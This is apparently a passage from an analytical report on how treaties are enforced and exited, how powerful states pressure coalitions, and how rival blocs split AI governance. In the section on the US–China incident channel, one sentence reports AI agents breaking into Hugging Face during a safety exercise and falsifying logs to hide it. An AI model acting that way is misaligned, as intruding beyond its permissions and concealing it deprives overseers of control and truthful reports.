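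Member states, not the three bodies, carry out serious penalties. UN members freeze assets, governments impose sanctions over chemical weapons, and the winner of a trade dispute raises its own tariffs. The same legal power can therefore be strong in one case and nearly useless in another. The WTO authorized both the EU and Antigua to retaliate against the United States, but only the EU had a large enough market for the threat to matter.

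### What high compliance rates can show

Such cases may make punishment seem more important than it is. The lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in the 1990s that states keep most of their treaty promises most of the time. Governments help write the treaties they join, and once officials have built a rule into their routines, following it is easier than reconsidering it. The Chayeses attributed most violations to unclear wording, a lack of money or skills, or the time it takes to change an economy.

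If so, a treaty body does more good by clarifying rules, publishing information and helping states that fall behind than by threatening them. Sanctions are hard to organise, and powerful states tend to use them selectively. The ozone treaty's committee fits this approach fairly well, since it tied aid for Russia and its neighbours to plans for returning to compliance.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued in 1996 that the need for enforcement depends on an agreement's depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. States usually gain more by cheating on a deeper agreement, so it needs a stronger penalty.

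Suppose a government gains 1 for every unit of restraint it avoids, and expects a penalty worth 3 if it breaks the treaty. It will keep a treaty that asks for 2 units and break one that asks for 5. Negotiators who foresee this will write only the first treaty, so the weak penalty limits how much the treaty demands. A researcher who later counts violations will find none, and might wrongly conclude that penalties are unnecessary.

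The trade system's history fits this reply reasonably well. Governments accepted binding rulings in the same negotiations that extended trade rules to services and intellectual property, where the rules required much more of them. Yet GATT's 80 per cent adoption rate shows that governments will often accept a ruling against them that they could have blocked. Chayes and Chayes seem to be right about many ordinary disputes and late reports. Their approach helps much less against a government like Assad's, which knew the rules and hid its weapons.

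Compliance figures also depend on what inspectors can see. Before 1991, Iraq would have counted as complying with its safeguards agreement. Its apparent record got worse because inspectors found an existing programme. A stronger inspectorate can therefore make compliance look lower even when behaviour has not changed.

Many treaties have no formal means of enforcement. The political scientist Barbara Koremenos examined a random sample of agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security. She reported in 2007 that only about half contained any provision for resolving disputes. These provisions were more common where states had strong incentives to cheat or faced great uncertainty.

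This suggests that governments often leave out a court because they don't expect to need one. It also makes simple comparisons misleading. Treaties with courts tend to deal with harder problems, so they could have more violations than other treaties even if their courts work well.

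## How states leave and how powerful states resist

A government that dislikes a treaty's rules can leave the treaty, or stay in and quietly stop complying. A powerful government can also block a new rule by threatening the states that support it.

### Legal routes out

Most treaties contain a withdrawal clause. The NPT requires three months' notice and the Mine Ban Treaty six. The Paris Agreement requires a year, and a party could not give notice until the agreement had been in force for three years. The Vienna Convention sets a default of twelve months, but *Exit Clauses* (Huysmans and Crombez, 2016) cites work by Koremenos in which more than half of the sampled treaties set a different period.

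Under the Vienna Convention, a government can cancel its notice of withdrawal at any time before it takes effect. Leaving ends its future duties under the treaty but not the obligations it has already incurred. The treaty stays in force for the other members, normally even if their number falls below the minimum that was needed for it to enter into force. A state can also argue for leaving on the grounds that circumstances have fundamentally changed, but only if the parties did not foresee the change and it radically transforms what the state still has to do.

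An exit that breaks these rules has no legal effect. *Terminating Treaties* (Helfer 2012) explains that a state that stops complying with the treaty after such an attempt is still a party and may be in breach. North Korea tried in 1997 to leave the main treaty on civil and political rights, which has no withdrawal clause. The UN committee that monitors the treaty answered that no party can leave, because the rights belong to the people living in each country. The UN Secretary-General also rejected the withdrawal, but on the ground that North Korea needed the consent of all the other parties.

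Quiet non-compliance requires no notice and attracts less attention than formal withdrawal. *Trump moves to pull US out of bedrock global climate treaty* (Freedman, Nilsen and Waldenberg, 2026) reports that the United States skipped its yearly emissions report under the UN climate convention while it was still a party. Governments also withhold dues or block appointments, as the United States did with the WTO's appeal judges. Canada far exceeded its Kyoto cap and then withdrew with effect from December 2012, the last month the cap covered, so it never faced the penalty for exceeding it.

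### How often states leave, and why

States rarely leave international organisations. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) counts 387 withdrawals across 534 organisations between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year. The rate has not risen in recent years, and about half of the states that left later came back.

One interpretation is that states use withdrawal mainly as a bargaining move. They are more likely to leave when their preferences have diverged from those of other members, and when they are losing power and expect to have less influence later. Governments carry out only about 10 per cent of their threats to leave. In 2018 the United States gave notice that it would quit the Universal Postal Union, which sets the terms for international mail. It cancelled the notice after winning lower costs for itself.

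Populist and nationalist governments were not systematically more likely to withdraw, and neither were members of organisations with strong enforcement. The second result is mildly encouraging for a coalition that wants to enforce its rules more strictly. But governments that fear strong enforcement may never join, and the data can't show how many stayed away. The count of withdrawals relies mainly on news reports and covers only bodies with a secretariat and regular meetings. It therefore excludes North Korea's exit from the NPT, which has no secretariat.

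One state's departure does not usually lead others to leave, although others are more likely to follow when a powerful state leaves. Britain left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, and eight more states had left by 2017. Organisations generally survive departures. They are more likely to collapse when founding members leave, but losing an economically powerful state can even help an organisation last if the remaining members unite.

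Leaving does have drawbacks. *Exit from International Organizations*, a 2025 book by von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, links withdrawal to lower investor confidence and a smaller chance of winning a temporary seat on the Security Council. The material losses were limited on average, at least for economic organisations. Using data on all treaties registered with the United Nations, Averell Schmidt found that after a state leaves a treaty, the remaining members ratify fewer agreements with it. Governments outside the treaty did not react this way, so the damage depends partly on how many states belong to it.

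### North Korea's one day of notice

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 and accepted full inspections only in 1992. The inspectors soon found that its account of its plutonium did not match their samples, and they asked to visit two undeclared sites. In March 1993 North Korea gave notice that it would leave. It suspended the notice in June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, and in 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two reactors.

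That deal collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would be out of the treaty the next day, because it had already served all but one day of its notice period ten years earlier.

The Vienna Convention lets a state revoke a notice of withdrawal but does not mention pausing one. If North Korea had in effect revoked its notice in 1993, it owed the other parties a new three months' notice. The parties have never settled the question, but waiting the full three months would probably have made little difference. The notice period is meant to give the Security Council time to respond. The IAEA's Board reported North Korea to the Council in February 2003, but the Council imposed broad sanctions only after North Korea's first nuclear test, in October 2006.

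South Korea and Japan have since lived beside a hostile nuclear power that rejects the treaty. Both have the industry to build their own nuclear weapons, but both have stayed in the treaty. The United States has promised to defend them, and leaving would put that promise and their imports of nuclear fuel at risk. Members can evidently tolerate a dangerous outsider if they have other protection and would lose a lot by leaving too.

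### The mine ban and Russia's neighbours

The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 forbids parties to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or touches them. It had 166 parties in 2025. Russia never joined, and other military powers outside the treaty include the United States, China, India and Israel, according to the American Society of International Law (ASIL, 2025).

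In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the Mine Ban Treaty because of the growing threat from Russia and Belarus (Liang, *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty*, 2025). Finland joined them in April. The three Baltic exits took effect on 27 December 2025, and MAG, a mine clearance charity, gave 10 January and 20 February 2026 as the dates for Finland and Poland. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that no humanitarian disarmament treaty had lost so many members before. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to produce mines again. *Poland withdraws from anti-personnel mine treaty in response to Russian aggression* (Sandboxx, 2026) reports that Poland had finished destroying its stockpile only in 2016.

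Supporters of the exits argue that it makes no sense to give up a weapon that the likely attacker uses freely. Human Rights Watch's *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) objects that the decision puts civilians at long-term risk. An analysis on ReliefWeb, the UN's humanitarian news service, notes that civilians made up 85 percent of recorded mine casualties in 2023, and argues that the exits signal resolve more than they strengthen defence.

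Finland and Poland joined in 2012, when Russia was also outside the treaty, so Russia's absence cannot by itself explain the departures. They came to see Russia as a greater danger after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. That danger did not force states to leave, since Norway also borders Russia and decided to stay.

The five states also had an American security guarantee, through NATO, yet they left the Mine Ban Treaty while South Korea and Japan stayed in the NPT. Part of the reason is probably that leaving had so few consequences. The Mine Ban Treaty has no trade penalty, no supplier group was prepared to cut them off, and the other parties only expressed "regret". Mines would also be useful in the first days of an invasion, before allies could arrive in force, whereas an ally's nuclear weapons can deter an attack from a distance.

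Ukraine could not leave as easily, because the treaty does not let a state at war complete its withdrawal. In July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty instead. The other parties replied in December that the treaty does not allow suspension. Their reply formally upheld the rule, but they have no way to make a country under invasion follow it.

### Pressing members one at a time

A powerful outsider can block a rule without defeating the whole coalition behind it, by giving each government a reason to leave voting yes to the others. Suppose nine governments are voting on a rule that needs six votes, and each would gain 4 if it passed. The outsider threatens to impose a loss of 1 on every government that votes yes. A government that expects six others to vote yes would get 4 by voting no and only 3 by voting yes, so it would rather vote no. If enough governments reason like this,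 the rule fails and none of them gains.

A government facing a threat of 5 would lose by voting yes even if its vote decided the outcome. The outsider doesn't have to threaten every government that heavily, because it needs to change only four of the nine votes, and it can start with the governments that depend on it most. If the threats work, the outsider loses nothing by making them, because it has nobody left to punish.

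### The shipping vote

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) came close to adopting a global charge on ships' emissions. Its Net-Zero Framework would limit greenhouse gases per unit of fuel energy, tighten the limit over time and charge ships that exceeded it. It would apply to ocean-going ships above 5,000 gross tonnes, which produce over 85 per cent of the sector's emissions. In April 2025, after the United States had walked out of the talks, 63 states voted for the draft and 16 against.

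Before the final vote in October, the American government threatened the framework's supporters with tariffs, port charges, sanctions and visa restrictions. The week of talks that followed may have been one of the most contentious in the IMO's history, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* (2025). Saudi Arabia's motion to adjourn for a year passed by 57 votes to 49. Greece and Cyprus, which have large shipping industries, broke with the rest of the EU and abstained.

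The choice of motion mattered because adopting the rules needed two-thirds of the votes, while adjourning needed only a simple majority. Even so, the 49 states that wanted to go ahead were far short of the 71 they would have needed if the same 106 states had voted on the rules themselves.

It is hard to say how many votes the threats changed. Oil producers had opposed the charge from the start. China supported the draft in April and voted for delay in October, but it does not give way easily to American port fees. Small states with large ship registries were more exposed, because an American charge on ships flying their flags would give owners a reason to register elsewhere, much as a bad ranking in port inspections does.

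| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | States approve the draft, 63 to 16 |
| October 2025 | States adjourn adoption for a year, 57 to 49 |
| March 2026 | The United States asks the IMO to drop the framework entirely |
| April–May 2026 | 55 countries speak for the framework, 51 for reopening or weakening it |
| November 2026 | Five days of talks fail to settle the differences |
| 4 December 2026 | The planned adoption session does not take place; talks move to 2027 |

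The spring result, reported in Datamar News' *IMO Net Zero Framework survives assault but adoption remains uncertain*, showed that the coalition had survived the adjournment but had not grown enough to win. The planned one-year delay has since stretched into 2027. PortNews' *IMO postpones vote on global shipping emissions rules until at least 2027* (2026) describes how the IMO extended an ordinary committee meeting over the day reserved for adoption, so no government had to vote against the rules. An observer quoted in cash.ch's *Kein verschärftes Klimaschutz-Regelwerk für die Schifffahrt* (2026) ("No stricter climate rules for shipping") named the United States, Saudi Arabia, Argentina, Panama and Liberia as the opponents. Panama and Liberia run two of the world's largest ship registries.

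The IMO's secretary-general spoke of tangible progress, but Tuvalu's transport minister called the week disappointing and said his country might take the matter to the International Court of Justice, according to WSOC-TV's *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* (2026).

### Europe's retreat on airlines

The EU had met similar resistance in 2012, over a rule it could adopt without other governments' votes. From January of that year, it required airlines to hold permits for emissions over the full length of every flight to or from a European airport. The EU's highest court had just upheld the rule against a challenge by American airlines.

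China forbade its airlines to take part without official permission and held up orders for Airbus aircraft. Airbus and several European airlines then appealed to the leaders of France, Germany, Britain and Spain, the countries where Airbus builds its planes. The US Congress passed a law allowing the government to bar American airlines from complying. In November 2012 the European Commission proposed to stop charging for flights to and from other continents for a year. The EU later extended the exemption several times but kept charging for flights within Europe.

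The official reason for the pause was to give the UN's aviation agency time to agree on a global scheme. The agency did so in 2016, but the scheme requires airlines to offset only part of the growth in their emissions, and countries did not have to take part before 2027. The EU's pressure thus led to a global scheme, but one much weaker than the EU's own rule.

Like the port inspectors, the EU had both legal authority and a market that outsiders needed. But its common rule did not protect it from pressure on individual members. China could concentrate its retaliation on one company and four governments, while the benefit of cleaner flights was spread across the world.

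In shipping, by contrast, the EU has so far kept its own charge, even though opponents at the IMO have blocked a worldwide rule. Since 2024 the EU has charged ships that call at its ports for their emissions, including half of those on voyages to or from other regions. Britain has similar rules. The opponents' ships are therefore still subject to European rules. German shipowners want a global framework because without one they face stricter requirements than their competitors.

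### What the United States left

The United States has the most power to resist a treaty from outside, and in 2025 and 2026 it left or began to leave an unusual number of international bodies.

| Body | Notice or decision | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Paris Agreement | 27 January 2025 | Out since 27 January 2026 |
| World Health Organization (WHO) | January 2025 | Out since 22 January 2026 by its own account; the WHO disputes this |
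| UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency | July 2025 | Leaves on 31 December 2026 |
| UN climate convention | 27 February 2026 | Leaves on 27 February 2027 |
| 65 other bodies | Presidential memorandum, 7 January 2026 | Varies by body |

The memorandum, reproduced in the Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), lists 66 bodies, including the climate convention. The break is smaller than it appears. Of the about 90 formal intergovernmental organisations the United States belongs to, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found only a handful on the list, such as the International Tropical Timber Organization. Many of the rest are forums, funds or UN offices. The UN University, which published their brief, is also on the list, but it has no member states, so the United States had no membership to give up. The United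 States stayed in the UN, where it has a veto, and the World Bank, where it has the largest vote.

The WHO lost the most money. The United States had supplied about 20 per cent of its operating budget, according to CIDRAP's *US formally withdraws from World Health Organization, leaving debt*. By early 2026 the WHO had cut 1,241 posts, according to Free Malaysia Today's *WHO chief says turmoil creates chance for reset* (2026). Other donors were also giving less, so the American exit does not account for all of the cuts. The WHO's head asked members to keep raising their fees until the fees cover half the budget, which would make the WHO less dependent on a few large donors.

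Whether the United States has fully left the WHO is disputed. When it joined in 1948, it reserved the right to leave on a year's notice, provided it paid its dues for the current year. It has not paid for 2024 or 2025 and owes between $260 million and $278 million, depending on the report. The WHO therefore does not regard the withdrawal as complete, and in May 2026 its assembly moved to suspend American voting rights by 2027.

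Argentina, which also announced its departure, had no right to withdraw, because the WHO's constitution has no general withdrawal clause. The assembly declined to recognise its exit and left open the possibility of its return (Sassmannshausen (2026), in *World Health Assembly Declines to Recognize Argentina’s Withdrawal From WHO*). It had treated seven Soviet-bloc states in much the same way after they walked out in 1949 and 1950. It listed them as inactive, and they later resumed their seats without rejoining.

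No state had left the climate convention before. A future American government could rejoin, and would have to do so before returning to the Paris Agreement. Just Security, a law and policy journal, suggests that many parties may be relieved to negotiate without the current administration, but that a long absence could make other countries less willing to act. Events at the WHO give some support to the first point, since its members adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, after the United States had stopped negotiating. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas think this might have been impossible if the United States had stayed in the talks, though nobody can test that, and the agreement covers fewer people without the Americans.

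### Outsiders that follow the rules anyway

A treaty can influence a great power that never joins. The United States stayed out of the Mine Ban Treaty because it wanted mines to defend South Korea. Yet for more than two decades it produced no new anti-personnel mines, used them only once, in Afghanistan in 2002, and became the largest funder of mine clearance. The treaty had no trade penalty, so the United States probably held back mainly because of stigma, the wishes of allies that had joined, and doubts about the weapon's usefulness.

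The restraint was easy to reverse. In 2024 the Biden administration agreed to give Ukraine mines that the treaty bans. On 2 December 2025, the month the Baltic exits took effect, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a new policy with no geographic limits on the use of such mines. Stigma restrains a state most when its close allies share it, and five US allies were leaving the treaty.

### Making exit and pressure costlier

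Long notice periods can outlast a government. The Paris Agreement bars a state from giving notice to leave in its first three years as a party, and the exit takes effect a year after notice. President Trump's 2017 decision to leave therefore took effect only on 4 November 2020, the day after he lost the election. His successor rejoined, and the United States was out for 107 days. By Trump's second term the three-year bar had expired, so the exit took one year.

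Such clauses may also attract members to a treaty. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) sets out the theory that a right to leave insures a government against bad surprises, while a long notice period protects it from sudden departures by others. Many investment treaties restrict exit further with sunset clauses, which keep protecting existing foreign investments for years after a state has left. Wu (2024) explains in *Strategized Exit* that these clauses were meant to lock in countries that import capital.

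A notice period does little to stop a state that leaves in order to do what the treaty forbids, as North Korea did. *Article XV* of the draft AI treaty from If Anyone Builds It tries to deal with this case. A departing state would give 12 months' notice and, during that time, help inspectors certify that it will be unable to build dangerous AI after it leaves. A government that intends to build such systems would have strong reason to refuse, so the clause would work only if the other parties were ready to act during those 12 months.

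A coalition can promise shared retaliation to deter pressure on single members. Suppose the outsider in the earlier example would lose 5 under the rule, and each of the nine governments agrees to impose a loss of 1 on the outsider for every member it punishes. The outsider would then lose 9 by punishing a single government, more than it would lose under the rule. The difficulty is that eight unharmed governments must start a quarrel on behalf of the ninth.

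The EU adopted a law against economic coercion in 2023, after China had blocked Lithuanian goods in a dispute over Taiwan. The law lets the whole EU respond with tariffs or other restrictions when another country coerces one member. A response needs the support of a large majority of member governments, so no single government can veto it. The EU had still never used the law by October 2025, when American threats split its members over shipping.

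## How rival groups of states divide the governance of AI

A government can refuse a coalition's rules more easily when it has another group to join. Governments have formed several groups on AI since 2024. The United States leads one and China leads another, and Kazakhstan is the only country known to belong to both. None of the groups has agreed on binding limits for frontier AI or can enforce any. The table shows where they stood in early December 2026.

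| Group | Members | Legal form | What members agree to do | Power to check or punish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica | 24, including the US, Japan, South Korea and the EU | Non-binding declaration | Cooperate on supply chains, investment and export controls | None |
| San Francisco Declaration | 10 Pax Silica members | Political declaration | Protect sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure | None |
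| World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | 38 founding members, including China, Russia, Brazil and Indonesia | Treaty that needs three ratifications; China gave the first in November | Cooperate on training, technology and standards | None |
| Council of Europe AI convention | Signatories include the EU, the US, Britain, Canada and Japan | Treaty, not in force | Keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Parties will monitor one another but cannot punish |
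| Paris Call | 6 countries and 10 companies | Voluntary pledge | Support outside testing and share alerts about serious incidents | None |
| Network of government AI institutes | 10 founding members, including the US, Britain, the EU and Kenya | Informal network | Compare testing methods and run joint tests | None |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | 40 experts on the panel; all UN members in the dialogue | General Assembly resolution | Assess the evidence and discuss policy | None |
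| US–China incident channel | The US and China | Political commitment | Warn each other of serious AI incidents | None; not yet operating in mid-November |

### Pax Silica and the pressure to choose

The United States launched Pax Silica with Japan, South Korea, Australia, Singapore and Israel in December 2025 to make the supply of minerals, chips and other AI inputs less dependent on rivals. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) counts 24 signatories, including the EU, which joined in late June 2026 after France initially objected.

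Members of Pax Silica, a US-led consortium, get some benefits that can be withheld from non-members. They can share in investment projects, and The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* describes a planned scheme, Pax Pass, that would speed their AI goods through Panama. They don't have to restrain their own AI development in return. In June, 35 governments signed a broader American statement on AI opportunity. Jacob Helberg, the US official in charge of Pax Silica, said then that governments should not approach AI mainly as something to restrict.

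On 15 November 2026, ten members signed the San Francisco Declaration: the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. In the State Department's text, which Tulsa Today published, they say they will jointly protect sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure. The text defines sensitive technologies as goods, software and knowledge that would give a hostile actor a meaningful military advantage or undue economic leverage. Critical infrastructure includes the ports, power supplies and communications that AI supply chains depend on. The signatories also plan five working groups, on subjects such as supply chains and security.

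The declaration names no goods, sets no deadlines and provides no penalties. It could still lead to a common export control list, because governments have to agree on what is sensitive before they can agree on what to withhold. But of the five places needed to make advanced AI chips, the United States, Japan and South Korea signed, while Taiwan and the Netherlands did not.

The US government has also considered making its group exclusive. In August, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter to the 35 governments that had signed the June statement. According to Outlook Business' *China Or US?*, the draft said that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing" and that the signatories could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with American ones. Reuters could not establish when the letter would be sent.

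The letter seems to have been aimed mainly at Kazakhstan, because the country had joined both Pax Silica and China's organisation. Outlook India's *US To Tell Partners To Pick Sides In AI Race With China* reports that Kazakhstan's government hoped Pax Silica would bring investment, technology and AI infrastructure. Three weeks later, in Shanghai, the country's president praised China's leadership in setting up the rival organisation. Brookings points out that the draft never names China, so its wording could also cover a project that Europe, Japan and South Korea set up on their own.

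### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to create WAICO in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Eight more soon joined, and SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists all 37. Most are in Asia, Africa and Latin America, and the 37 together have nearly half of the world's population and territory. By November the total had reached 38, and China had become the first to ratify, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

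WAICO deals only with civilian AI. According to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, its functions include matching countries that need AI services with countries that can supply them, training people, encouraging open-source development, and aligning national rules and technical standards. They do not include inspections or sanctions. A member can leave with one year's notice.

A council of all WAICO members makes decisions, by consensus if possible and otherwise by two-thirds of those voting. Two-thirds of the members must be present. With 38 members, 26 would have to attend, and 18 of them could pass a decision. China therefore has no formal veto. The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications, so WAICO could start with three members, and two would be enough to hold a meeting. Magliveras warns that WAICO's future will be in doubt if ratifications do not follow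 quickly.

WAICO's low threshold lets it open early, just as the High Seas Treaty could take effect once enough states had ratified it, but does not ensure that important states have joined. So far its main attraction is practical help. *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), an article from CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, reports that China has offered developing countries 5,000 places in AI training.

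Experts disagree about how much of a rival WAICO is. In *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), from the Slovak institute CEIAS, Michael Caster of the free-speech group ARTICLE 19 sees WAICO as an attempt to make state control of information a normal part of AI governance. CEIAS researcher Veronika Blablová thinks it mostly packages projects that China was already running with individual countries. Blablová's reading fits the evidence better for now, since WAICO has announced training and cooperation centres but no rules. Caster is concerned about what officials trained there will come to regard as normal, which will take years to show.

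### Groups outside the two camps

The Council of Europe convention is the only one of these arrangements that creates legal duties about how governments use AI. The European Parliament backed the EU joining the convention by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to the Ukrainian legal news site Sud.ua. The EU's ratification was still the only one in September 2026, and it does not count towards the three that must come from Council of Europe members.

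The convention covers public authorities and companies acting for them. Each party decides how to deal with risks from other companies, and no party has to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security. Even if the United States ratified it, which looks unlikely under President Trump, the convention would put few limits on the companies building frontier AI.

The Paris Call of 9 November 2026 addresses AI companies directly. President Macron brought together governments and developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports six countries and ten companies among the signatories. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Libnanews (2026) reports that developers promised to disclose known risks and to build in ways of interrupting their models. Tests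 should cover malicious use and loss of control, and a public directory would hold the non-sensitive results. The French announcement set no timetable or sanctions.

Government AI institutes, which test advanced models, have worked together in a network since November 2024. The network can make test results easier to compare, but it cannot make a company submit a model, and its members have very different resources. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* ("What an AI safety channel should include"), put the American institute's budget at $15 million a year and the British institute's at almost $90 million. Yet American developers released 59 notable models in 2025, compared with one from British developers.

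The UN has the widest membership. In August 2025 the General Assembly set the terms for a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in July 2026. Neither can make binding rules, and Magliveras notes that the UN is not discussing a treaty on AI regulation.

### Trump, Xi and Guterres on global rules

The Trump administration opposes global regulation of AI. In September 2025 the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to control AI centrally. On 19 November 2026 Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but said "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

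Xi Jinping presents China as the champion of coordination. At WAICO's launch, he called for AI to be a symphony of international cooperation rather than one country's solo performance. When the San Francisco Declaration came out, China's foreign ministry objected to "closed, exclusive groupings", according to VOA, the American government's international broadcaster. But China is slightly behind in frontier AI. It has objected to measures that could stop it from catching up, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Xi is therefore calling for coordination without offering to accept limits.

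UN Secretary-General António Guterres wants more than either government has offered. At the WAICO launch, he said that a handful of countries or companies cannot govern AI (KBC, *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026). On 23 November, he asked countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026).

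A year is a short but not unrealistic time to negotiate an AI framework. Governments negotiated the Montreal Protocol in about nine months, but they could build on the 1985 ozone convention, and the United States was pressing for strict limits. Neither condition holds for AI. A framework that every state could accept by late 2027 would probably resemble the 1992 climate convention, which has near-universal membership but did not require states to cut emissions.

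### The US–China incident channel

Trump and Xi discussed an official AI dialogue in Beijing in May 2026 but did not set one up. On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the talks left out chip export controls. So the United States was not offering chips in return for safety measures.

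Days later, after a summit in Washington, the US and China said they would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Bessent later said the dialogue would also cover how to assess advanced models before release and how to keep humans in control of them (EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026)).

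The channel was still not operating in mid-November. VOA, citing Reuters, reported that the two sides were relying largely on direct contact between senior officials.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This goes further than Xi and President Biden's November 2024 statement that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Nobody has explained what counts as a major action or how much a human has to do to be "involved", so each government can interpret the promise for itself.

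States cooperated and competed over AI in the same week. Ten countries signed the San Francisco Declaration on Sunday, the US government restricted Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centres on Monday, and the US and Chinese presidents met on Thursday.

A US-China channel for reporting AI incidents needs an agreed list of events to report. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology consultant Paul Triolo suggests that an AI agent breaking into websites or other online systems in either country would likely trigger a report. In July, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

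The American and Chinese governments also each have to learn of an incident before they can warn the other, and Lee and Hedlin argue that neither can reliably learn of one. No American federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents, and bills to require this have stalled in Congress. China's government has broad power over its companies, but it divides AI oversight among several agencies and has no specialised central institute like the American one.

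Mistrust could keep the two sides from using the channel even after it opens, because a warning might reveal what a secret model can do or a weakness that the other side could exploit. On 8 September, less than two weeks before the New York talks, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models by training on their output. China called the accusation groundless. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September summit's modest results may be close to the most the relationship allows.

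### How division weakens a coalition

Suppose the ten trading states from the earlier examples split evenly. Five accept limits on the harmful activity and cut trade with the rest. The other five form a group without limits. As in the earlier coalition of five, each state in the first group gets −2.5 and would get 2 by leaving, so members leave for the second group.

The restrained group would fail at this size even if the outsiders had no group of their own, because it is below the tipping point of six other members. A rival group raises the tipping point if it gives its members something valuable. When six others have accepted limits, a state gets 4.5 by joining them and 3 by staying out. If the rival group offers training and cheap technology worth 2, which a state would lose by changing groups, staying out is worth 5, so the state waits until seven others have joined. If the rival's offer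 is worth 5, the state waits for eight.

Whether states can belong to both groups matters for the American draft letter. If they can, a state keeps the rival group's benefits whether or not it accepts limits, and the tipping point stays at six. If the group with limits demands exclusive membership, states must also give up those benefits to join. Exclusivity may still make sense for Pax Silica's present purpose, which is to keep technology from China, but it would hinder the group if it later wanted to recruit as many states as possible to a safety agreement.

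A split between the two largest states does more damage than a split among small ones. In the earlier version with two large states, a small state joins once both large states accept limits, even if no other small state has. If only one does, the effects of trade with the two large states cancel out, and the small state joins only after all seven other small states have. By this reasoning, the United States or China could do much to keep other countries out of a coalition led by the other, even without threatening anyone.

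Some states depend more on the United States, and others more on China. Japan and South Korea rely on American protection, while Laos and Cambodia trade heavily with China. Each power would therefore find some countries easy to recruit and others nearly impossible.

Rival suppliers also weaken the threat to withhold technology. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from two of its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This would have included citizens of Pax Silica countries. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the order. A government that loses access this way can turn to Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Blablová thinks sudden changes in American policy make China look like the steadier partner.

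China's chips are not yet a full substitute for those from the American group. A country that wants to train a frontier model, including China, still depends mostly on companies in that group. The division has therefore reduced American leverage over the use of AI more than over its development.

Standards may also diverge. Exame's *O que é a WAICO, a nova organização mundial de inteligência artificial* (2026) ("What is WAICO, the new world AI organisation") predicts that international companies will face different rules depending on which bloc is closest to their market. For a company that sells in both, this is mainly an added expense, since it can meet the stricter rule everywhere. The safety problem arises when models cross borders freely, because people in countries that require a safeguard can download a model without it from the other bloc.

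Blablová cites studies that found the safeguards of some leading Chinese models easier to get around than those of comparable Western ones. WAICO would give its members safer models if it promoted stricter testing, but if it only helped the Chinese models spread, more people would use models with weaker safeguards.

The effects of division described above are still hypothetical, because no coalition has limits on AI to enforce. Governments are choosing between offers of chips, investment and training, and are not yet changing groups to escape strict rules.

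### Two treaties on cybercrime

Rival regimes have formed before, and cybercrime is a close parallel. The Council of Europe's Budapest Convention of 2001 requires parties to outlaw acts such as hacking and computer fraud, help one another collect electronic evidence and keep a contact point open around the clock. Countries outside Europe can join, and the United States has.

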